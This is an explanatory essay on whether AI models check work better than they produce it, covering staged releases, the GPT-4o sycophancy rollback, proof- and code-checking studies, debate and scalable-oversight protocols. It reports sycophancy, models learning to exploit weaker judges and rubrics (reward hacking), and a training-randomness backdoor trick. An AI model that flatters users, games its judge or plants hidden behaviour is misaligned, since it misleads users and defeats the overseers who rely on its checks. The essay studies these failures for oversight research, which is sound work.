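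The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began in 1987 to test whether these drugs prevented deaths. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the researchers gave 755 patients encainide or flecainide and gave 743 a placebo. They stopped this part of the trial early, after following patients for an average of 10 months. Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on placebo, and 3.6 times as likely to die from a heart rhythm disturbance. The researchers continued with a third drug, but *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that they stopped that trial too, in 1992, because of higher mortality.

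The drugs had suppressed the extra beats as intended, but they could also cause dangerous rhythms through a route that the surrogate didn't capture. More data on how well the drugs suppressed extra beats would not have revealed this danger, so the researchers had to count deaths.

The trial's result can also be applied too broadly. All the patients in CAST had had a heart attack within the previous two years, but *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the result to people with quite different heart conditions.

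### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A chatbot company can count clicks and ratings within hours, but measuring whether the conversations are good for people is harder. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks a model passed before release. OpenAI tested the model on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. It also ran safety tests, which focused mainly on malicious users. Then it gave the model to a small number of ordinary users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

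Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The measurements looked good, and OpenAI released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The testers' doubts were right in this case, but OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so this case alone can't show how much weight such doubts deserve.

OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately but together may have made the model sycophantic. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's A/B tests also used such ratings as one of their measures. A model that had learned to please users would tend to score well on these ratings, so they were a weak check for sycophancy.

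OpenAI completed the release by Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

### Staged release as a check

OpenAI found the fault within days of the full release and could undo the update. Supporters of staged release would make this kind of correction part of the check, with deployment as its final stage. An organisation gives a new policy to 1% of users, then expands it to 10% and then to everyone if the results are good, or withdraws it if the results are bad.

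A good statistical argument supports releasing a policy in stages. In Jajoo's example, running the new policy seven times gives as reliable an answer as 143,982 records of the old one. A staged release also measures how people respond, so evaluators don't have to assume it. If somebody notices that a policy is harmful when it has reached only 1% of users, the other 99% avoid the harm.

But the organisation still has to measure the right thing. The A/B test of the GPT-4o update was a small first stage, and the update passed it. OpenAI has since committed to treating problems such as sycophancy as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release and comment on them. They can report problems that nobody thought to measure, although they may differ from ordinary users.

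Slow effects limit how much a staged release can reveal. If a policy's main harm takes two years to appear, each stage has to last at least two years to detect it. An organisation that adopts a new policy every month will have 24 in force before it learns how the first turned out. By then it may struggle to tell which policy caused a given harm.

Some effects don't appear in a small trial however long it lasts. A navigation app that sends 1% of drivers down a quiet street saves them time, but if it sends everyone there, the street jams. Similarly, a jobseeker who gets help may take a job that somebody else would have had. Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested this in France by varying across local areas the share of jobseekers who were offered help. They found in 2013 that the gains came partly at the expense of other jobseekers. Comparing whole areas reveals effects that stay within an area,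 but a policy that changes a worldwide market leaves no unaffected area for comparison.

A small trial is also likely to miss rare harms, as drug trials do. A harm that affects one chatbot user in a million would probably not occur in a trial of 10,000 users, but it would affect about 500 people among 500 million.

Finally, a trial can harm people. In the part of CAST that tested encainide and flecainide, 63 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 on placebo. The trial was still worth running, because doctors were already prescribing such drugs and might have continued for years without it. The researchers could stop giving the drugs once they saw the deaths. Stopping doesn't help when the first use does permanent damage that spreads. If a policy releases gene-edited insects and they breed in the wild, nobody can limit the release to 1% of the country or reverse it.

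## Do AI models check work better than they produce it?

People can't vet everything an open-ended system proposes, so developers increasingly ask AI models to do it. Models can usually pick out the better of their own answers, but even strong models have accepted many answers with subtle errors. This evidence only partly supports what developers often assume, that a model may recognise a good answer even when it can't write one.

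### Letting a model filter its own answers

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the generation-verification gap as the improvement a producer gets from having its answers checked. A model f answers a question many times. A checker g, which may be the same model, scores each answer, and a rule turns the scores into weights. The reweighted model, written f[w(g)], gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times its weight. If J is the average quality of a model's answers, then

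gap(f, g) = J(f[w(g)]) − J(f).

In the simplest version, answers that score above a threshold get a weight of 1 and the rest get 0. The gap is then the accuracy of the passing answers minus the accuracy of all answers. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question and had the checker score each answer once.

Any checker that passes right answers more often than wrong ones produces a positive gap, so the gap shows that a model's judgements contain useful information, but not that anyone can rely on them. Suppose that 40% of a model's answers to a question are right, and that it passes 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Half of the answers that pass are then right, compared with 40% of all its answers, so the gap is 10 percentage points even though the model accepted most of its wrong answers.

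The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier. On school and competition mathematics, the medium and large ones generally had a positive gap, and the smallest mostly had none. On a set of 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8%, and filtering raised its accuracy by 17 points. Smaller models in the same family gained nothing, although a person can check a grid that size quickly. A task that is easy to check in theory can still be too hard for a particular model to check.

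On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point even for a model that answered 41% of them correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned the fact in training or didn't, so checking adds little.

When models were repeatedly trained on their own filtered answers, the gap almost disappeared within two or three rounds, and the answers became less varied. A model that fails to recognise a rare correct answer will filter it out, and may then settle on a wrong one.

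### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Later work qualifies the trivia result. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models could confirm a fact earlier in training than they could produce it, but more training usually closed the gap.

Newer commercial models show a similar pattern with real facts. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time. It accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. The models eventually did well at both recalling and checking share prices, which training data cover much better, but never fully did so for lottery numbers, which appear on few pages.

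The two studies also used different wrong answers. Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, and a model's mistakes are likely to look plausible to it. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false answers, which can be easier to reject, as a model needs to know very little to rule out "Banana" as the capital of France. Chandak and colleagues found that a small model could learn to pick the correct answer from two options on a popular test 83% of the time without seeing the question. A high score for recognising answers may therefore come partly from superficial clues.

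Models can also accept outdated answers when checking. After Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a changed fact, the models produced only the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one.

### Why training a judge first can help

Developers can train a model on people's preferences in two ways. The direct way trains the model to make the preferred answers more likely. The other way first trains a judge, called a reward model, to predict the preferences, then uses reinforcement learning to train the model to score well with the judge. The second way usually works better, which is puzzling because the judge learns from the same preferences and can't add information to them. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two ways lead to the same model under idealised conditions.

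Their explanation is that a good judge is often simpler than a good producer, so it takes less data to learn. In a maze, for example, a judge only has to check whether a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a producer has to choose the right turn at every junction. Once training has found a simple judge, reinforcement learning only has to search among producers that score well with such a judge.

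One experiment compared two ways of training small models to write summaries, one with a judge and one without. Both used the same preference data, starting model and optimisation method. In the version with a judge, the producer wrote 25 summaries of each text, the judge ranked them, and the producer learned to prefer the top-ranked summary to the bottom-ranked one. This version had a win rate 10–12 points higher, with GPT-4o choosing the winners.

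If the explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as producing. Swamy and colleagues built two such tasks:

- The producer wrote summaries of only two words. Such a short answer needs no planning, so choosing the words is about as simple as judging them. The advantage fell to about one point.
- The score became ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the same order. A perfect judge would have to know the reference summary for every text, and a producer that knew it could simply copy it. The advantage disappeared.

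The first result could also arise because two-word summaries leave little room for any method to improve. The second is more convincing because further direct training still raised the score slightly, so the models had not reached the limit. The experiments support the explanation for summaries, but they used small, old models and provide little evidence of how large the advantage is in current ones. A judge can also be easy to learn and useful for training but not accurate enough to vet a finished product.

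### Judging fiction

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) measures the gap between checking and writing for short stories, which have no exact check. The gap is the average quality of the story a model picks from N of its own, minus the average quality of a single story. With GPT-5.2 judging quality, two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, picked better stories as N grew, and the larger model gained more.

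Using a judge to train the writing model is harder. When the judge scored stories against a fixed rubric, or list of criteria, the training score kept rising, but the stories stopped improving after a few hundred steps. The writing model had learned to exploit the judge, much as models learn to exploit weak software tests.

The paper's method makes this harder in two ways. A frozen copy of the original model compares stories in pairs instead of scoring each one, and the rubric gains a new criterion every 100 steps, which receives half the weight. The stories then kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Human readers preferred the trained model's writing to the original's in 70.5% of comparisons. Their preference is important evidence because a result based only on GPT-5.2's opinion could have reflected its own tastes. The result shows that a model's rough judgements can improve its average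 output, but not that the model can tell whether a particular story is good.

Somebody also has to write the rubric. Chen and colleagues, whose models judged programs much better than they wrote test suites, point out that writing a standard is a form of producing, while applying it is judging. A model may therefore be good at applying criteria but poor at choosing them.

### Subtle errors in mathematical proofs

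Proofs written in ordinary language are a harder test, because one bad step can invalidate a long argument. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Human experts spent over 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps and found 58% of them correct. Each model then checked its own solutions, and on most problems it judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly.

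This is less encouraging than it sounds, because a checker that approves every step would do exactly as well at checking as at solving. It would be right about every correct step and wrong about every bad one. To do better at checking, a model only has to reject more bad steps than good ones. When Pandit and colleagues tested 29 checkers, the weaker ones approved almost everything. Judging by its scores, Llama-3.3-70B caught only about one bad step in ten.

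Newer models had the same weakness in July 2026. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing proofs and on checking 888 proofs that experts had graded. The table shows four of the models. Its first column covers problems at the level of a doctoral qualifying exam.

| Model | Problems proved | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 48.9% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
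| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.2% | 95.2% | 38.7% |

If half of a set of such proofs were valid, a proof that Claude Opus 4.8 passed would have only a 61% chance of being valid, and one that GPT-5.5 passed would have a 75% chance. GPT-5.5 also rejected some invalid proofs without identifying the real error. When Kong and colleagues required it to identify the error, its rejection rate fell from 73.3% to 55.1%.

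These proofs were harder to check than average because Kong and colleagues chose ones on which another model's repeated verdicts disagreed. But an organisation checking a strong producer's work will also mostly face errors that are hard to spot, since a strong producer makes fewer obvious ones. Consistent with this, Song and colleagues found in 2024 that the gap for a given checker shrank as the producer became more capable.

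Some of the failures come from how people instruct the checker. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small open models were at most about 10% less accurate than leading models on competition proofs, though up to 25% less consistent. With better instructions, Qwen3.5-35B matched Gemini 3.1 Pro. But *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in October and found considerable room for improvement.

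A reference helps models check proofs as much as an answer key helps them check problems. In Kong and colleagues' study, gpt-oss-120b also compared other models' verdicts and explanations with the experts' analysis of each proof. Its assessments agreed with those of human experts 96.7% of the time, but an expert had to find the errors first.

### Do better producers make better checkers?

In the table, Claude Opus 4.8 proved far more than gpt-oss-120b but checked no better, which suggests that a model that is better at proving isn't always better at checking.

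Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, found a much closer link in general instruction-following. They ranked 15 models by how often GPT-4o preferred their answers to a baseline model's, and then by how well the models agreed with GPT-4o about which of two answers was better. On two sets of instructions, the rank correlations were 0.84 and 0.97, where 1 means identical rankings.

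These correlations apply to clear cases. Liu and colleagues discarded more than half of the comparisons because GPT-4o changed its choice when the order of the two answers was reversed, and the correlation dropped considerably when they included those comparisons. Using GPT-4o for both rankings may also have strengthened the correlation, because a model with preferences similar to GPT-4o's would do well in both roles.

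A correlation across models doesn't show that any of them judges better than it produces. All 15 could be poor judges and still rank in the same order on both tasks. The correlation can help someone choose a checker for everyday answers, but in specialised work they would need to test the checker on the kind of error they fear. For research proposals, where experts often disagree, the best model in the TASTE study matched expert preferences only 60% of the time.

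### Finding an input that breaks a program

Researchers can also ask a checker to prove its verdict. In *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025), Sinha, Goel and colleagues gave models 324 incorrect programs from programming competitions and asked for an input that made each one fail. The best reasoning models of early 2025 succeeded on fewer than 9%. Based on its competition rating, one of them, OpenAI's o3-mini, could solve an estimated 48% of the same problems from scratch.

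The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the models had to solve ordinary problems but find unusually well-hidden errors. Sinha and colleagues favoured programs that had passed all the original tests before another contestant broke them, and removed those that random inputs could easily break.

Still, giving o3-mini a correct solution raised its success rate only to 9.3%. Knowing how to solve a problem evidently isn't enough to find the error in someone else's solution. The model has to search for a counterexample, so this kind of checking is itself a form of production.

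Newer models do much better. Deng, Li and colleagues reported in *Beyond the Verdict* (October 2026) that Claude Opus 4.8 broke 77% of an easier set of faulty programs and 67% of a harder set. The programs in the harder set had passed the standard tests before somebody found an input that broke them, so they resemble many of those in the 2025 study. The two studies' results aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is too large to come only from the choice of programs.

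Deng and colleagues also show that a verdict alone can mislead. Without tools, the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B called about 87% of these programs faulty but could break only 17% of the easier set and 11% of the harder one. On another set, in which two-thirds of the programs were faulty, its verdicts were right about 65% of the time, slightly less often than if it had called every program faulty.

Deng and colleagues improved a model's checking by training it to run code and giving most of the reward for finding an input that actually broke a faulty program. Its success rate at breaking programs rose from 41% to 63%, and the accuracy of its verdicts rose from 71% to 87%. In an earlier run that rewarded only correct verdicts, the model almost stopped running tests, because guessing "faulty" usually earned the reward.

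The trained checker then helped a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, revise its answers to the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics problems. The expected score was 385 points, above the gold-medal threshold, compared with 335 when the larger model received feedback from the official judging system under the same limit on submissions. So a small checker can help a larger producer. But the training depended on correct solutions and on programs that tested whether inputs were valid, so somebody had already solved the training problems.

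### Shared blind spots

Checking a model's work with the same model is risky, because whatever caused a mistake may also stop the model from noticing it. In Pandit and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. This could be a blind spot, but GPT-5 also caught the fewest errors in Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions, so the errors may just have been subtle.

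Using a model from another company helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent. Davidson and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with Gemini 3 Flash on questions about share prices. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors coincided more than twice as often as they would have by chance. Two checkers that each miss 10% of bad artifacts will both miss 1% of them if their errors are independent, and 2% if their errors coincide twice as often.

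Having one model check the same work many times has mixed results. Pandit and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick checks by gpt-oss-20B barely helped, while letting the model reason longer in a single check helped a lot. Kong and colleagues instead built a checker that accepts a proof only if all eight of its checks accept it.

When a model checks a proof several times but catches errors only occasionally, the verdict can depend on how its votes are combined. Suppose each of eight independent checks has a 30% chance of catching a flaw. A majority rule would reject the flawed proof only 6% of the time, while a rule that rejects it if any check fails would do so 94% of the time. The stricter rule also rejects more valid proofs. If each check wrongly rejects a valid proof 5% of the time, about a third of valid proofs will fail at least one of the eight. If the model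 cannot detect the flaw at all, it will accept the flawed proof on every check.

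## Can a checker reject what it cannot check, or demand evidence with it?

A checker that can't detect a flaw can still avoid accepting the flawed artifact by rejecting anything it doesn't fully understand. It can also ask the producer for evidence that makes the artifact easier to check. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, think these options make delegating hard tasks to AI systems workable. John Wentworth thinks they fail for the flaws that matter most, because nobody rejects or questions an artifact that seems fine.

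### Sending work back

Wentworth argued that writing a program that halts is easier than recognising one, and Christiano replied with an example about piles of sand. Anyone can make a pile more than six inches tall by making one of twelve inches. Deciding whether somebody else's pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies takes precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall". But a person who wants a tall pile can just ask for a taller one. Someone who wants a program that halts can likewise send back any program that doesn't obviously halt.

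The theorems about undecidable properties don't rule this out, because they let a checker decline to judge.

Leike applies the same rule to research by AI systems. In his essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he recommends mistrusting such research and discarding whatever people can't rigorously evaluate. He thinks plenty of research would remain, because people evaluate research fairly well. Writing a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet two committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. But two committees choosing at random would agree more than 60% of the time, because the conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions. At 77% agreement, each committee rejected nearly half of the papers that the other accepted.

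The rule also depends on the checker knowing when it can't judge an artifact. If it knows, it will reject the artifact and at worst lose a good one, but a checker that is confidently wrong will accept a bad one. A commenter on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* expects confident mistakes to be rare with a good reviewer, who asks for a simpler version of anything hard to follow. They don't seem rare among AI checkers. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% of the invalid proofs in the study by Kong and colleagues, although it may have been unsure about some of those.

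### Flaws that nobody knows to look for

Wentworth argues largely from the things in his house. He expects that if he researched his keyboard, chair or carpet in depth, he would usually find it bad in ways he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. A badly placed screen, for example, makes people hold their necks at a slightly awkward angle. The pain comes hours later, and connecting it with the screen takes some investigation. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. Rejecting doubtful products wouldn't help these buyers, because they don't suspect that anything is wrong.

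Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that Wentworth was arguing against the wrong claim. Shah and Christiano hold that checking is easier than producing, which can be true even when checking is hard. A buyer who overlooks a fault in a refrigerator would still have struggled to build a better one. Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, also rejected Wentworth's description of Christiano, saying that Christiano finds it hard to tell whether someone is good at their job.

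Shah is right about the comparison that matters when deciding whether delegation is worthwhile, but deciding whether an artifact is safe to accept is different. Wentworth points out that if even one property is both necessary for survival and hard to check, people can't safely outsource the work of achieving it. A chair is still worth buying if it has a hidden fault, but an AI system may not be if it has a hidden plan to deceive its users.

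Leike himself describes a flaw that a careful reviewer would miss. Programs that train AI models use random numbers, and a malicious author who controls only those numbers can plant a hidden behaviour in the model. A reviewer who has never heard of this trick could read all the code and approve it with confidence. He adds that if code is too dangerous to run before review, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw that someone has hidden in it.

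Christiano proposes having other AI systems look for the flaws. Telling whether code has a security hole is very hard, but confirming one that somebody has pointed out is usually easy. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, makes the same argument about bugs. A critic can name the input that triggers the bug and the line that goes wrong, so a person only has to check those.

Christiano challenged Wentworth to produce a vulnerability that stays hard to confirm after someone has explained it. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common, so the shortage of examples proves little. The evidence from software favours Christiano on this point. Outside firms reviewed candidate software flaws from Claude and confirmed 94% of them, though deciding which ones mattered took much more work.

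But when a critic finds nothing more to report, the artifact may be sound, or its remaining flaws may be beyond the critic.

### Optimisation against the check

A checker is more likely to make confident mistakes when the producer works hard to pass the check. In a 2022 discussion of Leike's plans, Wentworth argued that, of all possible ten-page documents, far more would look to a human evaluator like good proposals for making AI safe than would both look good and be good, because each additional demanding condition shrinks the set enormously. Another participant gave the illustrative numbers of 2^200 proposals that look promising, of which 2^100 would work. A random choice among the promising ones would then have a 1 in 2^100 chance of working.

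Christiano objected that the argument applies just as well to human authors, and that it leads to the same pessimistic conclusion however good the evaluators are. The objection seems right. The count would matter if producers chose at random among everything that passes, but they don't. Mathematicians publish mostly true theorems, even though incorrect proofs that could fool a referee vastly outnumber correct ones.

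The outcome depends on whether a search reaches good work or a successful deception first. Christiano thinks that deception is easier when the evaluation is short, but that good work soon becomes easier than deception as evaluations get longer and well-informed critics take part.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the producer did learn to deceive. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its answer correct. They had the true answers but used them only to measure accuracy. The judge's approval kept rising, while the model's accuracy peaked and then fell. Without an answer key, the researchers would have seen only the approval rise. When they weakened the judge further, the model learned to exploit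 it sooner.

### What rejection costs an open-ended system

A checker that rejects whatever it cannot check is more likely to reject good work when that work is unfamiliar. Suppose that 90% of a system's good artifacts resemble earlier ones and 10% do not, and that a strict checker accepts 95% of the familiar ones but only 10% of the unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar artifacts then make up about 1.2% of the good ones it accepts. If the system builds on what passes, as AlphaEvolve does, each round moves it further towards the kinds of artifacts the checker can already check.

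Leike argued in the 2022 discussion that wrongful rejections matter much less than wrongful acceptances, because more computing power can produce more candidates. This works only if the checker sometimes accepts each kind of good artifact. Under strict instructions, GPT-5.4 rejected every research proposal, so generating more would not have helped.

The loss is largest when the checker judges an artifact by its resemblance to past successes, and small when it tests a property directly, as with the sphere arrangement. Christiano's "try again" also assumes the producer can make a clearer version. A programmer can easily write another program that halts, but the first proof of a hard theorem may have no simple version yet.

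### Certificates

Instead of asking for a simpler artifact, a checker can ask for a certificate along with it, such as a Lean proof term.

Certifying algorithms attach a certificate to every answer. Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that nobody shares a table with someone they have quarrelled with. If each guest is a point and each quarrel is a line between two points, this is possible exactly when the graph is bipartite, meaning that the points can be coloured with two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour.

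Suppose Ann has quarrelled with Bob, Bob with Cat, Cat with Dan, and Dan with Eve. A host asks a program whether two tables are enough to separate everyone who has quarrelled. The program can answer "yes" and seat Ann, Cat and Eve at one table and Bob and Dan at the other. The host checks each quarrel against the seating. If Eve has also quarrelled with Ann, the answer is "no", and the program supplies the cycle Ann, Bob, Cat, Dan, Eve, Ann. Tables must alternate along the cycle, but it has five people, so Eve ends up at Ann's table.

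One of these certificates always exists. The program seats one guest at the first table, everyone who has quarrelled with that guest at the second, everyone who has quarrelled with them at the first, and so on. It then repeats the process for any guests it hasn't reached. If two enemies end up at the same table, a chain of quarrels connects each of them to the guest the program started with. Those two chains, traced back to where they meet, form an odd cycle when joined by the quarrel between the two enemies.

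Finding the answer was already easy here, so the benefit is that the host can trust it without knowing whether the program has bugs. In the 1990s, the developers of LEDA, a library of graph algorithms, had a program for deciding whether a graph can be drawn without crossing lines. They learned it was faulty when someone sent them such a drawing of a graph it had rejected. They later made certificates a principle of the library.

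George Necula and Peter Lee extended the idea to software in 1996 with proof-carrying code. The owner of a computer publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a program must not write outside its own memory. A stranger sends a program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The owner's computer works out from the program what the proof has to establish, checks the proof, and runs the program only if the proof is valid. In their tests on small programs that filter network traffic, checking took a few milliseconds.

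This suits open-ended systems because the owner can write the policy before knowing what programs will arrive. The policy doesn't cover whether a program does anything useful. Amazon has used proofs for similar rules in Cedar, a system that decides who may access what. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) illustrates the approach with a rule that a single "deny" must override any number of "allows", and mentions that work on Cedar's Lean model found four bugs that testing had missed.

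### Questioning a stronger prover

Some claims have no known short certificate, but a checker may still be able to confirm them through an interactive proof, in which it questions a more powerful party called the prover.

Suppose a prover claims that two large graphs differ by more than the labels on their points. The checker secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which one it was. If the graphs do differ, a powerful enough prover can always answer. If they are the same apart from their labels, the shuffled graph contains no clue, so the prover has to guess. A prover making a false claim passes 20 rounds about once in a million attempts.

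Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed in 1990 that a prover can also justify a count, such as the claim that exactly 10^20 assignments satisfy a formula:

1. The checker turns the formula into a polynomial P(x₁, …, xₙ) that equals 1 at satisfying assignments and 0 at all others. The claim is then that P adds up to 10^20 over all assignments of 0s and 1s.
2. The prover sends a polynomial g(x₁), which should be the sum of P over every variable except x₁. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 10^20.
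3. The checker picks a random number r₁ and asks the prover to justify the value g(r₁) in the same way, using x₂.
4. After n rounds, no variables remain, and the checker calculates P(r₁, …, rₙ) itself.

A prover who starts with a false total has to send a wrong polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so checking at a random point almost always either catches the prover or forces them to send another wrong polynomial. With 100 variables, 400 clauses and arithmetic modulo a prime of about 10^30, the checker accepts a false count with a probability below one in 10^25. The checker does little work, though the prover may have to do an enormous amount.

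These proofs assume a checker that never makes a mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies a person who questions a language model and may carry out a check wrongly. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes such an error. If the checker in the graph example misrecords one answer in ten, requiring all 20 answers to be correct would reject an honest prover 88% of the time. Requiring only 15 would accept an honest prover about 99% of the time and a guessing one about 2%. More rounds would improve both figures if the mistakes are independent, but repeating a question won't help if the person misunderstands it.

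### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to extend interactive proofs to questions that need human judgement. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, each trying to expose the other's mistakes, and a weaker judge picks the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an AI system submits a large change to some software and its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, the opponent disputes a step that calls a library, and the argument narrows to which version of the library is in use. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

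Debate can in principle settle claims whose full justification is far too long to read. A judge can't go through a complete winning strategy for a 50-round game, but can learn which side wins by watching two perfect players play it once.

Real debaters aren't perfect. In 2020, Beth Barnes reported that debates between people ran into what she called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater breaks a claim into so many parts that everyone can know one is false but nobody can find it. Suppose the debater claims that a 2,000-bit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The opponent can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but to win they have to choose a range that contains a factor, and no publicly known method can find one efficiently. A judge could run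 the quick test too in this case, but most arguments have no such test.

Obfuscated arguments are a serious problem for Christiano and Leike's claim that a flaw is easy to confirm once somebody points it out, because nobody can point out the flaw in an obfuscated argument. If the judge accepts every argument in which the critic can't locate an error, obfuscated arguments will pass, but if the judge rejects every argument the critic merely distrusts, the critic can defeat sound ones.

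Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing the opponent's job. The prover still breaks the claim into parts, but the opponent, now called the estimator, only estimates the probability that each part is true. The prover then chooses a part and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part, and human judgement decides the last step. The prover gets a larger reward for exposing larger errors in the probabilities.

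If one of an argument's ten parts is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each part a 10% chance of being false. The prover can't do better than pick a part at random. That part will usually be true, so the estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points. Repeating this at the next level reduces the error to about one point. The prover therefore earns very little from an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

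An honest AI prover wins only if it knows the answers to the parts it proposes and the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part changes its answer with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ·ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. Overturning the claim would require a quarter of the favourable studies to change their answer, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its parts to be true, ρ is 10.

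The bound on the estimator's work rises steeply with ρ. Over d rounds, an honest prover is guaranteed a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), and the estimator has to keep its errors smaller than that. The bound grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, which for five rounds contributes a factor of about 17 million when ρ is 4 and a trillion when it is 10. These are worst-case bounds, and real debates may need much less work.

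The protocol rejects a true claim if all the arguments for it are unstable. This protects the judge, but the rejected claims are likely to include new ideas that depend on long chains of reasoning. The theorem itself was also hard to check. An earlier version used a faulty definition of stability that made the main result wrong, and three of the authors found and corrected the error.

### Experiments with people and AI critics

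In early reading-comprehension tests, debate often failed to make judges more accurate, according to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026). It did better when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, human judges were 88% accurate with debate and 60% without it. The debaters can quote the hidden text, and a quotation that a computer has checked against that text works much like a certificate.

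Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without a hidden text. They recruited 507 people across five experiments and chose little-known scientific and technological subjects. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with the wrong general belief. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters.

| What the human judges had | Correct before | Correct after |
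|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A single AI adviser, assigned the true or the false side | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, then a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements from debate are unlikely to be due to chance, and they show that adding an opponent protects people better than leaving them with a lone adviser. But an accuracy of 57.6% is far too low for vetting anything important, since random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. It seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance.

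Debaters can also appeal to a judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges gave written reasons for 196 decisions in debates where one side used an argument that exploited a cognitive bias. They sided with that debater 62% of the time. Judges tended to be more accurate when they relied on physical evidence, though the sample was small.

AI critics have helped more when the task is to find faults in a specific document. Leike reports that in work OpenAI published in 2022, critiques from a model helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people reviewing court rulings against debtors who had not responded to a lawsuit. The assistant made reviewers more accurate (n = 204). They sometimes relied on it too much but still caught most of its mistakes. These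 reviewers had a list of specific requirements, such as the date of the last payment, so they knew what to look for.

Leike proposes measuring how often people miss flaws by inserting a subtle flaw into some answers and giving each reviewer either the original or the altered version, with or without an AI assistant. Because the experimenters know where the flaw is, they can count confident mistakes directly. The inserted flaws may differ from the ones a capable producer would make.

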